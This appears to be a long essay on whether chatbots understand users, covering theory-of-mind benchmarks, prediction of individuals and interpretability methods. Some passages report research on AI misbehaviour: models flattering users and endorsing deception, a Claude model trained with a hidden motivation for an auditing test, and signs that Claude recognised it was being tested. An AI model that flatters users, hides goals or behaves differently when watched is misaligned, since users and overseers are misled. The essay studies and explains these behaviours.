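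That zero needs context, because a program wrote the hard tasks using mostly examples that models of this kind had already failed. On the standard tasks, two Gemini models completed the job more often than they answered the questions correctly (39 per cent against 28 for one, and 43 against 28 for the other). OpenAI's o3 completed the job only 13 per cent of the time but answered correctly 34 per cent of the time. Models do not always know more than they can act on, and neither ability reliably predicts the other.

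### Conversations with people

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether theory of mind helps in ordinary conversations. They took GPT-4o and a small Llama model and applied four methods that raise models' scores on story tests. The improved versions were no more reliable at helping simulated users with maths, coding or editing. In counselling conversations, the improved GPT-4o got better ratings, but when 100 people chatted with different versions, the gains were often too small for them to notice.

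A model can also get better at following users' preferences without improving consistently on tests of belief reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, trained three small models on conversations with simulated users. The assistant in those conversations had access to the user's hidden beliefs and goals, but the models being trained saw only the resulting dialogue. All three became better at following users' preferences, with gains of 27 to 41 percentage points on one test. Two also improved on separate tests of belief reasoning, but the third got better on one set of questions and worse on another. Someone choosing a chatbot that adapts to them would therefore learn little from its score on belief-reasoning tests.

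Companionship develops over months and may depend on connecting things a person said far apart. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who fails an exam, falls out with their mother and weeks later panics about another exam. A good companion would see that the user is afraid of failing again and would not just offer general comfort. The paper simulates 2,000 users, each over two to three years, who have private thoughts and express only some of them.

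On average, nine models scored 34 per cent at inferring traits and preferences that users had never stated, and 56 per cent at keeping up with changes in a user. Another model, which could read the users' private thoughts, gave them an average of 29 per cent for emotional support. Most of the nine were smaller, cheaper versions, so their developers' best models might do better. GPT-5-mini scored 54 per cent on keeping up with changes when it had the whole history, but averaged 44 per cent when it searched for relevant passages instead. Perhaps an old remark about hating a job looks as relevant in a search as a recent one about having left it.

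In 2025, Laban and colleagues split the instructions for tasks such as coding over several messages, and fifteen models did 39 per cent worse on average. The models often guessed too early and then stuck to the guess. In a conversation about the alarm, a model might decide after one message that the user is depressed and then interpret everything else in that light. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, so the models were able to do these tasks but failed to use that ability in conversation. This is a good reply to the claim that they lack the ability, but a user who reveals things one at a time is still likely to get worse answers.

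### When agreement looks like insight

Models do relatively well on standard tests of working out what someone feels. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found this too, but models scored below people on measures of sharing a feeling. People also rate models' replies highly. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters judged replies to 101 posts by people seeking support, and gave GPT-4 Turbo's replies an average empathy score of 4.18, compared with 3.71 for replies by human writers. But the raters had not written the posts, so they could not check whether a reply was right about the person who had.

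Another approach is to measure whether the user feels better. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, simulated users in 328 distressing situations and interrupted the conversations with 1,152 upsetting events. Someone who regretted their choices in life might be compared with more successful relatives at a family gathering. The model did not learn about the event directly and had to infer it from the user's next message. One of the study's measures is simply the user's average mood over T turns:

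baseline emotional level = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T

Here, s is an estimate of the user's mood after each turn. A version of GPT-4o performed best overall in English among nine models whose weights are not public.

But a model can also cheer people up by agreeing with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and that version might have scored well on a measure of mood alone. Cheng and colleagues found in the same year that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. If a user writes that their sister is selfish for not lending them money, the reply "You deserve more support than this" may make them feel understood, but a model can write it without any insight into the user or the sister.

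Agreement does not prove a lack of insight either. People who rank replies may prefer ones that take their side, so training could teach a model to agree with users even when it can tell that they are wrong. We could test this by giving the model the same story from the sister's point of view, or as a story about two strangers. If it sides with whoever is writing but judges the strangers fairly, it can evidently judge better than its replies to users suggest. If it also misjudges the strangers, flattery does not fully explain its errors.

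### Predicting a particular person

If a friend really understands you, they can often guess what you would say. In 2024, Park and colleagues tested whether a model could do this for 1,052 Americans. Each person gave a two-hour interview about their life and opinions. The researchers gave a model the transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person. It gave the same answers as the person about 69 per cent of the time. But people do not always agree with themselves, and when the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers. The study used this as the standard:

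normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Many survey questions have a popular answer, so a model can score well on them without knowing anything about the individuals. Suppose 75 per cent of people say yes to a question and people repeat their own answer 90 per cent of the time. A program that said yes for everybody would have a normalised accuracy of 0.83. A score of 85 per cent therefore does not show that the model knew these people 85 per cent as well as they knew themselves.

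Without the interviews, when the model had only facts such as age, sex and political views, its normalised accuracy was lower, at 0.71. Its accuracy also varied more across racial and political groups, as we would expect if it was relying on stereotypes. If you know only that someone is a 67-year-old retired teacher, it is reasonable to start with what is typical of such people. It would be a failure of understanding to keep the same guesses after she told you about herself, but the model's guesses improved when it had the interviews.

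Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2025, Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the real people in nineteen new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins may have predicted what most people would say while capturing little of how individuals differed. An interview might reveal more than a questionnaire, but to show that it understands an individual, a model would still have to predict that person's answers better than a good guess about people in general.

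### Knowing the definition

In a 2025 study, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to recognise examples, produce them or edit them to fit. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, then completed one with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no.

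A few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme can usually hear one. If models misunderstand in other ways, they could pass the exam without having the understanding that a pass indicates in people. A chatbot might define catastrophising, the habit of expecting the worst, very well but miss it in a user who writes that one bad review will end their career.

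A similar problem occurs with beliefs. Wang and colleagues mention SimpleToM, a 2024 test in which models could correctly identify a person's state of mind and still mispredict what that person would do. In one story, Mary carries a can of crisps to a supermarket till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. A model might correctly answer that Mary does not know about the mould, yet predict that she will report it instead of paying.

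The rhyme might be a performance error, since the model receives tokens and not sounds, but this would not explain why a model misses catastrophising. Students also recite definitions that they cannot apply, so the argument depends on people doing this less often than models do, or in more predictable ways. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a higher score on definitions would not show that they do. Researchers need to test the use of a concept separately, as Slater and Juneja did for beliefs about who knows what.

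### Users have no answer key

Every test above has a way to check the model's answer. The writer of a story knows what John saw, and a simulated user comes with a written record of its private thoughts. When a real person writes, "I'm fine, I just stopped setting the alarm," nobody has such a record, and the person may not know why they stopped.

The results support some confidence in particular skills. Good models can often work out what someone will believe from what that person has seen, and GPT-5 could adapt to an opponent over many rounds. So it is reasonable to ask a chatbot how a colleague might take an email, provided we tell it what the colleague knows. The results are much weaker for long conversations and individual differences, which matter more when users want the chatbot to understand them as individuals. None of these scores measures how often a chatbot is right about the reasons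 for a stranger's behaviour, such as why they have stopped setting their alarm.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking people to write down privately what was going on in their lives before talking to a chatbot, then asking the chatbot what it thought was going on. For comparison, a close friend could guess from the same conversation, and a program could give the most common explanation for everyone. If the chatbot's guesses matched the private accounts more often than the program's did, it would have learned something about these particular people. But a guess could match someone's account and still be wrong, because people sometimes misunderstand themselves.

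## In what sense can developers not see inside a model?

Looking at how a model produced a good reply is the obvious way to find out whether the reply came from an inference about the user or from a stock question. According to the argument from opacity, nobody can do that, not even the developers. Developers can record every number inside the model, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

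### Recording a single message

Imagine a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, in which the vector for each token is 4,096 numbers long. Each layer produces a new version of the vector, so for a single token we can record this many activations:

32 × 4,096 = 131,072

If a tokeniser splits "I'm fine, I just stopped setting the alarm" into ten tokens, the message gives us 1,310,720 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.6 megabytes, roughly as much as a phone photo. We could also save each layer's intermediate results and the model's weights, which would fit on a memory stick.

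Suppose that number 1,204 in the vector for "alarm" at layer 17 is 0.37. We can list every number that the network multiplied or added to get it. But we cannot tell from this list whether 0.37 has anything to do with mornings, the user's mood or the comma after "fine". If we replace "alarm" with "timer", the number might fall to 0.21, but most of the other 4,095 numbers in the vector would change too.

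*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes trained networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because we can write down the whole function a network computes. But we generally can't tell what, if anything, the parts of that function represent, so we can't follow how they combine to produce an answer.

### Four meanings of "black box"

People sometimes call a system a black box because its owner keeps its workings secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company that owns it keeps its workings secret, but its documentation suggests that they are simple enough to follow, so someone with access could probably explain a defendant's score. Most commercial chatbots are also secret in this way, because the company's staff have the weights but users and most outside researchers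 do not. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone make the recording described above.

The numbers inside a model are visible to its developers but unintelligible. Neither publishing the weights nor technical training solves this problem. Jenna Burrell's widely used list of the sources of opacity separates a lack of technical knowledge from secrecy and from the scale and complexity of the system. A user who took a course in machine learning would learn how the network computed a value such as 0.37, but would be no closer to knowing what that value stands for.

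"Black box" can also mean that **nobody can predict the model's behaviour**. This is false in one sense, because developers can run the model on a message and get the exact probability of every possible next token. But they cannot tell in advance what it will do with all the messages they haven't tried. We can fully understand a system's mechanism and still be unable to predict its behaviour. A pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it soon becomes unpredictable, even though we know how it works. We can also predict a system without understanding it, as regular chatbot users do when they expect a kind reply.

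Finally, people may mean that **nobody designed the mechanism**. This is true of language models, but it doesn't follow that nobody can understand the mechanism. Nobody designed the method that the small network used for modular addition, but Nanda and colleagues worked it out in enough detail to write down its formula.

| What "black box" might mean | Developers | Outside researchers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
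| The owner hides the numbers | False | True, unless the weights are public | Usually true |
| The numbers are visible but unintelligible | Largely true | Largely true, where the weights are public | True of any model they could download |
| Nobody can predict the behaviour | True of untested cases | True, with fewer test results to go on | True, with mainly their own chats to go on |
| Nobody designed the mechanism | True | True | True |

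The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to an observer. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains that, on his definition, a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant to knowing how it works. A model can therefore become less opaque as research advances. What is relevant also depends on what the person is trying to find out. If a chatbot has forgotten about a user's divorce, the user needs to know whether the product saved a note about it, and the model's weights would not show that.

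Humphreys's definition is very demanding. It makes fridges opaque to almost everybody, because hardly anyone knows everything relevant about their own fridge. A more useful question is what a particular person does not know, and whether they could find it out.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives a pessimistic answer to that second question. It describes virtually all systems trained on large datasets as opaque in principle as well as in practice, at least in core aspects, so that no human may be able to understand them. The evidence fits opacity in practice, but it seems premature to claim opacity in principle. A large network might have no description short enough for a person to grasp, but researchers have already found partial descriptions, and nobody has established a limit on how much more they can find.

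### What developers say they do not know

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are often surprised to learn that developers do not understand their own creations. A food delivery app lets you tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. But when a model summarises a document, Amodei says, nobody knows precisely why it chooses some words over others. He credits Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's general design, its data and the training algorithm, but they do not decide the exact structure that training produces.

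Amodei exaggerates when he calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But his account of what Anthropic did not know is still useful evidence, because a company has little obvious reason to overstate its ignorance of a product it wants banks and hospitals to trust.

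Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by researchers at more than a dozen institutions, write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. People specify the "how" with a rule that the training procedure applies to each weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty

The slope measures how fast the penalty for bad predictions rises as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.498. The training procedure updates all 8 billion weights this way, repeatedly. It contains nothing about alarms, grief or people who say they are fine. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students often write such a procedure in their first machine learning course.

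Developers can know the training rule without understanding everything that happens when a computer applies it billions of times. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the dynamics of learning as opaque too, separately from the predictions of the finished network. The small addition network's designers, for example, had written its training rule but still had to investigate why the network could suddenly solve new sums.

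Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it inappropriate at best to say that we do not know how these networks work. They argue that we know the networks' structure because we built them, and that we also know what they are for and which mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. They add that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways we cannot predict. They think that talk of mystery serves to sell AI.

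The blogger kripken (2026), who has a background in neuroscience and computer science, answers them with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a chess engine, the top level is its task, which is to choose good moves. The middle level is its method, which might be to look up stored positions or to calculate three moves ahead. The bottom level is the code running on a processor. An opponent who knows that the engine calculates three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. Knowing that it plays chess or having access to its processor would not help with this. According to kripken, we understand networks at the top and bottom levels but not at the middle one.

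Guest and colleagues are right about the top and bottom levels. In the alarm example, the network's task is to give a helpful reply, and it does this by multiplying and adding. But it could use the same operations to produce a stock question or to make an inference about the user, and either could serve the task. On a model-based account, whether the model understands the user depends on the method, which lies between the task and the arithmetic.

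In a passage that kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues ask whether understanding one unit implies understanding many. It doesn't always. Researchers knew exactly what each unit of GPT-2 Small computed before they discovered that the model completed the sentence about John and Mary by dropping names that appeared twice. Nothing about a single unit would have led them to expect this. The two sides partly disagree about what "understanding" means, and kripken allows that both uses are legitimate. But a developer who knows a network's structure and purpose usually still can't describe how it produced a particular reply.

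Programmers can read the method of an older program, such as Schank's, straight from its source code. A neural network requires more interpretation. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. The network might rely on whether the ears are pointy or floppy, or on whether the pupils are slits or circles. Both rules give the same answers for ordinary photographs, and the weights aren't labeled with the rule the network follows, so researchers have to find indirect ways to tell.

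### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations carry information about low mood. They could collect 2,000 messages, ask people to label each one, and record the activations from one layer. A simple probe learns how much weight to give each activation and adds them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

The x's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers the probe learns. If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the message as low in mood. The researchers test the probe on messages it was not trained on. Because the probe combines all 4,096 activations, it can find information that no single activation carries.

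Barez and colleagues describe studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to catalogue many kinds of information in networks, from grammatical categories to sentence length. But they warn against concluding too much from these findings, because a network may contain information it does not use. Researchers can check by removing the information from the activations and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes.

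A probe might also learn the labels itself rather than find them in the model's inner states. Researchers can check for this by assigning labels to words at random and training the probe on those. If it gets 90 per cent of the real labels right and 85 per cent of the random ones, its success shows mainly that it is good at learning labels.

Even a probe that passes these checks may have learned the wrong thing. Budding describes a vision model that seemed good at recognising horses but was responding to a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its test scores did not reveal the problem. If the sad messages came from a support forum and the cheerful ones from a travel site, a probe could learn to tell the two websites apart. Choosing better messages would fix this, but the labels would still record how each message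 sounded to the people who labelled it, and they might believe a writer who begins "I'm fine".

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for. Ideally, they could write down what each of the network's units responds to. This worked to some extent in early networks for recognising pictures. Amodei describes a unit that detected cars by combining other visual signals with those from a wheel detector, which had to find wheels in the lower part of the car. But when he and his colleagues examined language models, they found that most units responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

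They called this superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by using a pattern across several units for each concept. In a tiny invented case, two units are enough for three concepts:

| Concept | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Work | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Illness | −0.50 | −0.87 |

If we look only at the first unit and find −0.50, we can't tell work from illness. If a text involves both sleep and work, the patterns add up to 0.50 and 0.87, which matches none of the rows. If it involves all three, the patterns cancel out and both units are at zero. The arrangement works as long as few concepts come up at once. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for far more patterns that barely interfere with one another, but any one of its numbers can then be part of the patterns for a great many concepts. This may be why we couldn't tell what 0.37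 meant.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the patterns. It converts the 4,096 activations into a much longer list, perhaps a million numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from this list. Training lowers a penalty with two parts:

penalty = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

Each number in the long list is the strength of one feature. The first part of the penalty makes the list keep the information in the activations, and the second makes it use as few features as it can. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. In the invented example, a good autoencoder would turn the activations 0.50 and 0.87 into 1 for sleep, 1 for work and 0 for illness. Researchers name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have another model do so.

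This is how researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature and more than 30 million others in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei mentions a feature for literal or figurative hedging and hesitating, which "I'm fine, I just…" would probably activate. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. The total is a guess, but researchers looking for the cause of a particular reply could easily find that it is not among the known features.

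Barez and colleagues also catalogue several faults in autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. More seriously, if researchers train the same kind of autoencoder twice from different random starting points, they get partly different features. This makes it hard to argue that either set contains the concepts the network uses, although features that appear in both are better candidates.

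Features can also divide in ways that make them easy to misread. A small autoencoder might have one feature for sadness, while a larger one has separate features for grief, loneliness and disappointment. The larger one might still have a general sadness feature that doesn't activate for grief, because the grief feature already covers it. Someone who checked only the sadness feature while the model processed a letter about a dead brother would wrongly conclude that the model had represented nothing sad.

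### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not explain how the network got from a message to a reply. Circuit tracing tries to follow the steps. Amodei reports that researchers traced how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together led to "Austin". The model used this intermediate step rather than just a memorised link between similar questions and "Austin".

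Researchers can trace a circuit by replacing parts of the network with a stand-in made of features, which is easier to read. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and keep the strongest links. For example, if the Texas feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to Austin has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. They then test the circuit by intervening. Swapping Texas for California should change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and if it doesn't, the trace has missed something.

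Budding describes a similar intervention, in which researchers changed a model's learned association so that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin instead of Paris. The model then stated that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. This is better evidence than if it had only repeated that the tower was in Berlin, because the edit had consequences the researchers had not put in directly.

Of these methods, circuit tracing gives the most detailed explanations, but each one covers very little. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. The stand-in may also reach the right answer by a different route from the original network. We can recognise sensible reasoning from Dallas to Austin in a diagram because we already know how it could go. It is easier to mistake a plausible explanation for the network's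 actual method when the model goes from a message about an alarm to a question about mornings, since there is no agreed way to make that step.

### Putting activations into words

The outputs of all these tools need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of the same model. The first processes a text in the normal way and supplies an activation, here meaning the whole vector for one token. The second, called the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes an explanation of it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation:

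activation → explanation → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nobody knows what the correct explanations are, but this training does not require them. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, and the explanations indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the word.

A close match shows that the explanation contains enough information to rebuild most of the activation, but the explanation may still include false statements. In one case, the verbalizer wrote that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Anyone can catch an error like this by checking the text, but they have nothing similar to check when an explanation is wrong about the model's reasoning.

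Anthropic therefore tried the method on a case where it knew the answer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor then had to find the motivation without seeing the data that had caused it. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without them, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. So the explanations contained real information about the hidden motivation, though an auditor who had them still usually failed to find it.

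Other results are harder to interpret. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, 16 per cent of the verbalizer's explanations suggested that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data. We would expect this pattern if Claude had noticed it was being tested. But the verbalizer is also a language model, and an activation could carry enough information about the text for the verbalizer to work out for itself that the text looks like a test.

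The same doubt would arise if the explanation of the activations for the alarm message included the claim that the user might be depressed. The original model might have inferred this, or the verbalizer might have inferred it from activations that recorded little more than the words of the message. Researchers could edit the explanation to describe the user as happily retired, use the reconstructor to turn it into an activation, and put that activation into the original model. If the reply changed to suit a retired person, the model would at least be able to use such information. If the reply didn't change in this way, the claim about depression would seem more likely to be the verbalizer's own inference.

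A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to its inner processing, because a network can do a good deal of computation without putting it into readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much.

Verbal explanations also take a lot of computation, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining all ten tokens of the message about the alarm at all 32 layers would take 96,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Anthropic says it is impractical to use the method on every token of a long transcript. The company looks for themes that recur across explanations instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods.

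In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, a short review of the debate about explainable AI, Knoks and Raleigh report an older objection to explaining one opaque system with another. The objection comes from Durán and Jongsma, who were writing about medicine. A doctor may find an explanation of a diagnosis appealing and believe that it represents how the network reached its answer, but for all the doctor knows, the system that produced the explanation is as opaque as the network. This applies directly to a verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model it explains. The objection does not show that the explanations are false, but it is a good reason to want independent tests like the one with the hidden motivation.

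Knoks and Raleigh themselves think that a simplified account of a network can provide some genuine understanding. Engineers rightly use Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed, even though it is not strictly true. But they know that they are leaving out relativity and why it makes no difference to a bridge. Researchers with a list of features or a paragraph from a verbalizer often don't know what is missing, because finding out would require the knowledge of the network that they were hoping to get. An explanation of the reply about the alarm could be correct in everything it mentions and still omit whatever caused the model to produce its question.

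## What follows if nobody can see inside?

Interpretability research has so far produced partial explanations, and Keller and Eisenmann note that these cover processes simpler than the abilities people most want explained. Even if the sceptic is right that nobody can yet explain the reply about the alarm, we still have to work out what that implies about whether the model understands the user.

### One argument with three endings

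The argument from opacity begins like this:

1. A system that understands a person and a system that doesn't can give the same good replies.
2. The difference between them lies inside the system.
3. Nobody can see inside a language model well enough to find that difference.

Therefore, nobody knows that a language model understands the person it is talking to.

Some people conclude that the model only simulates understanding. Others conclude that it may well understand, since nobody has shown that it doesn't. Still others conclude that nobody can say whether it understands.

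Published sceptics usually don't argue from opacity. Nissani argues from the ambiguity of text and Searle from the nature of programs, and both arguments would be just as strong if researchers could explain every activation. People who start from opacity tend to draw practical conclusions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, describes "black-box skeptics" who dismiss the models as too unreliable for rigorous work. Keller and Eisenmann mention linguists and cognitive scientists who would rather build smaller, interpretable models. You could agree with either group and still think that today's models understand a good deal.

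In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) comes closest to a negative verdict based on opacity. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It gets 120 test sums right, but Worden says we learn only about those 120 sums, because the rest of the table could contain anything. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a short theory of how it works, and the theory covers sums that nobody has tried. He thinks a large neural network is like the table, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of weights, from which nobody can derive anything general. He concludes that we should use such a network only inside a guardrail that prevents harm whatever the network does.

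Worden is too pessimistic about testing. Suppose the 120 sums are a random sample of those people will ask for, and the table gets 2.5 per cent of those sums wrong. It would then get all 120 right only about 5 per cent of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore give us good reason to think that errors are rarer than that, even without a theory of the table. He also says that a tractable theory of a neural network is impossible, but the small network that learned modular addition was a list of weights too, and researchers found its formula. His warning still holds for cases unlike any in the tests, but it is about reliability, which is different from understanding, since a friend can understand you very well and still give unreliable advice.

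An essay by a Google researcher, Agüera y Arcas (2022), *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, is the obvious source for the other two endings. He told LaMDA, a Google chatbot, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke. LaMDA named the bottle when asked what broke. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA named the violin. Agüera y Arcas answers the objection that LaMDA was only manipulating symbols, with no idea what breaking is, by saying that we don't know how to tell real understanding from fake. Until we do, he argues, we should "retire the idea of 'fake understanding.'"

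He is confident about understanding, in any sense we could test, but he treats feelings and personhood differently. On his view, we can test whether a machine understands a concept, as teachers test their students, but it is unclear how we could test whether its feelings are real. He writes that another being's interior state "can only be understood through interaction", so he thinks there is no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who".

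Agüera y Arcas's advice to retire the idea of fake understanding is premature. A shopkeeper who can't tell a good forgery from a real banknote has no reason to give up the idea of forgery, because there is still a fact about who printed the note. Agüera y Arcas could reply that we know what to check about a banknote but not about a mind, but sometimes we do know what to check. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a version of GPT-2 that reliably judged whether film reviews were favourable. Researchers looked inside and found that it relied on actors' names, which happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Changing an actor's name often reversed its judgement. "Fake understanding" is a reasonable name for this, and it could be discovered by looking inside the model as well as by interacting with it.

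### What a missing test does to the odds

If nobody knows whether a language model understands a person, we can't conclude that it does or that it doesn't. In 1840, nobody knew of a planet beyond Uranus, but Neptune was there. Nobody had ruled out a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury either, and astronomers later spent decades looking for one, but it doesn't exist.

The claim that a language model "may well understand" is ambiguous. If it means only that nobody has ruled understanding out, it follows from our ignorance, but we learn very little from it. If it means that understanding is fairly likely, it needs evidence, which our ignorance doesn't provide.

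The odds calculation that showed why a predictable reply is weak evidence of understanding also shows the effect of not having an internal test. Using invented numbers throughout, suppose the odds are even that the model understands the user, and a good reply is 90 per cent likely whether it does or not. Suppose also that researchers have an internal test, such as suppressing a pattern for low mood and checking whether the reply changes as it should. A model that understands has a 60 per cent chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 10 per cent chance.

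- After a good reply: 1 × 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.
- If the model then passes the internal test: 1 × 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the probability rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent.
- If it fails the internal test: 1 × 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, so the probability falls to about 31 per cent.

If nobody can run the internal test, the probability that the model understands stays at 50 per cent. Someone who concludes from opacity that the model only simulates understanding is assuming that it failed the test, and even a failure would leave a 31 per cent probability that it understands. It is also a mistake to think understanding likely because nobody has refuted it, since that assumes the model passed. Imagining the result doesn't change the estimate either. The model has a 35 per cent chance of passing, and if we weight the probabilities of understanding after a pass and after a failure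 by how likely each result is, they average 50 per cent.

People who start elsewhere stay elsewhere:

| Starting estimate | After a good reply, with no internal test | If the model passes the test | If the model fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 80% |

This may be why opacity seems to support whatever people already believe. Someone who puts the chance that a machine understands at 10 per cent learns that nobody can see inside, stays at 10 per cent and feels vindicated. So does someone who started at 90 and stays there. Each conclusion is just the person's starting estimate, which opacity gave them no reason to change.

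Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if the search would probably have found it, as when you look round a small garden for an elephant. It is much harder to say how likely a search of a language model would be to find understanding if it were there. Queloz and Beckmann describe *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task by itself. They found several sets with little in common. If a model can do the same job by several routes, finding one of them idle is weak evidence about whether it has another. In the calculation, that means a model that understands might often fail the test, so a failure should change our estimate less.

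The model that learned street directions in Manhattan shows that a verdict can go badly wrong without an internal test. Keyon Vafa reasonably inferred from its invented roads that it had no real conception of the city. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague, Freitas, have since recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from the model's activations, which overturns that conclusion. But on long routes and forced detours, the model recorded the taxi's position too weakly, and noise could make it act as if the taxi were at a different junction.

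### Other people are opaque too

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and nobody can trace how your friend's brain got from your message to their reply. If we replace "a language model" with "a friend" in the argument from opacity, all three premises seem just as true. Yet almost nobody concludes that their friends only simulate understanding. Agüera y Arcas points out that we are no more aware of most of what happens in our own brains than of what happens in anyone else's.

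So opacity is no reason to think the model is less likely than the friend to understand a person. A sceptic has to name some other difference, and there are at least two good ones.

When I ask a friend whether they have nothing to get up for, I usually ask because I have understood something about them. My friend has the same kind of brain and learned to talk in the same way, so it would be strange if something completely different led them to ask me the same question. This reasoning gets weaker as the other creature gets less like us. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that we can extend what we know about human consciousness to chimpanzees but not to AI, where we hit an "epistemic wall" because all our evidence comes from living organisms.

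The other difference is that a model's training provides a rival explanation of its replies. A chatbot trained on millions of sympathetic messages could write one without understanding who it is for. Friends also pick up stock phrases, especially for condolences, but they know far fewer, and these run out when you tell them something unusual. So when a friend asks the right question, it is better evidence of understanding than when a chatbot does.

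But researchers can study a model in ways they can't study your friend. They can record everything that happens in it, run it again from exactly the same state with one word changed, and alter its activations halfway through a reply. If they repeated a question to your friend, your friend would remember being asked the first time. Goldstein and Levinstein even claim that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (quoted in Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*).

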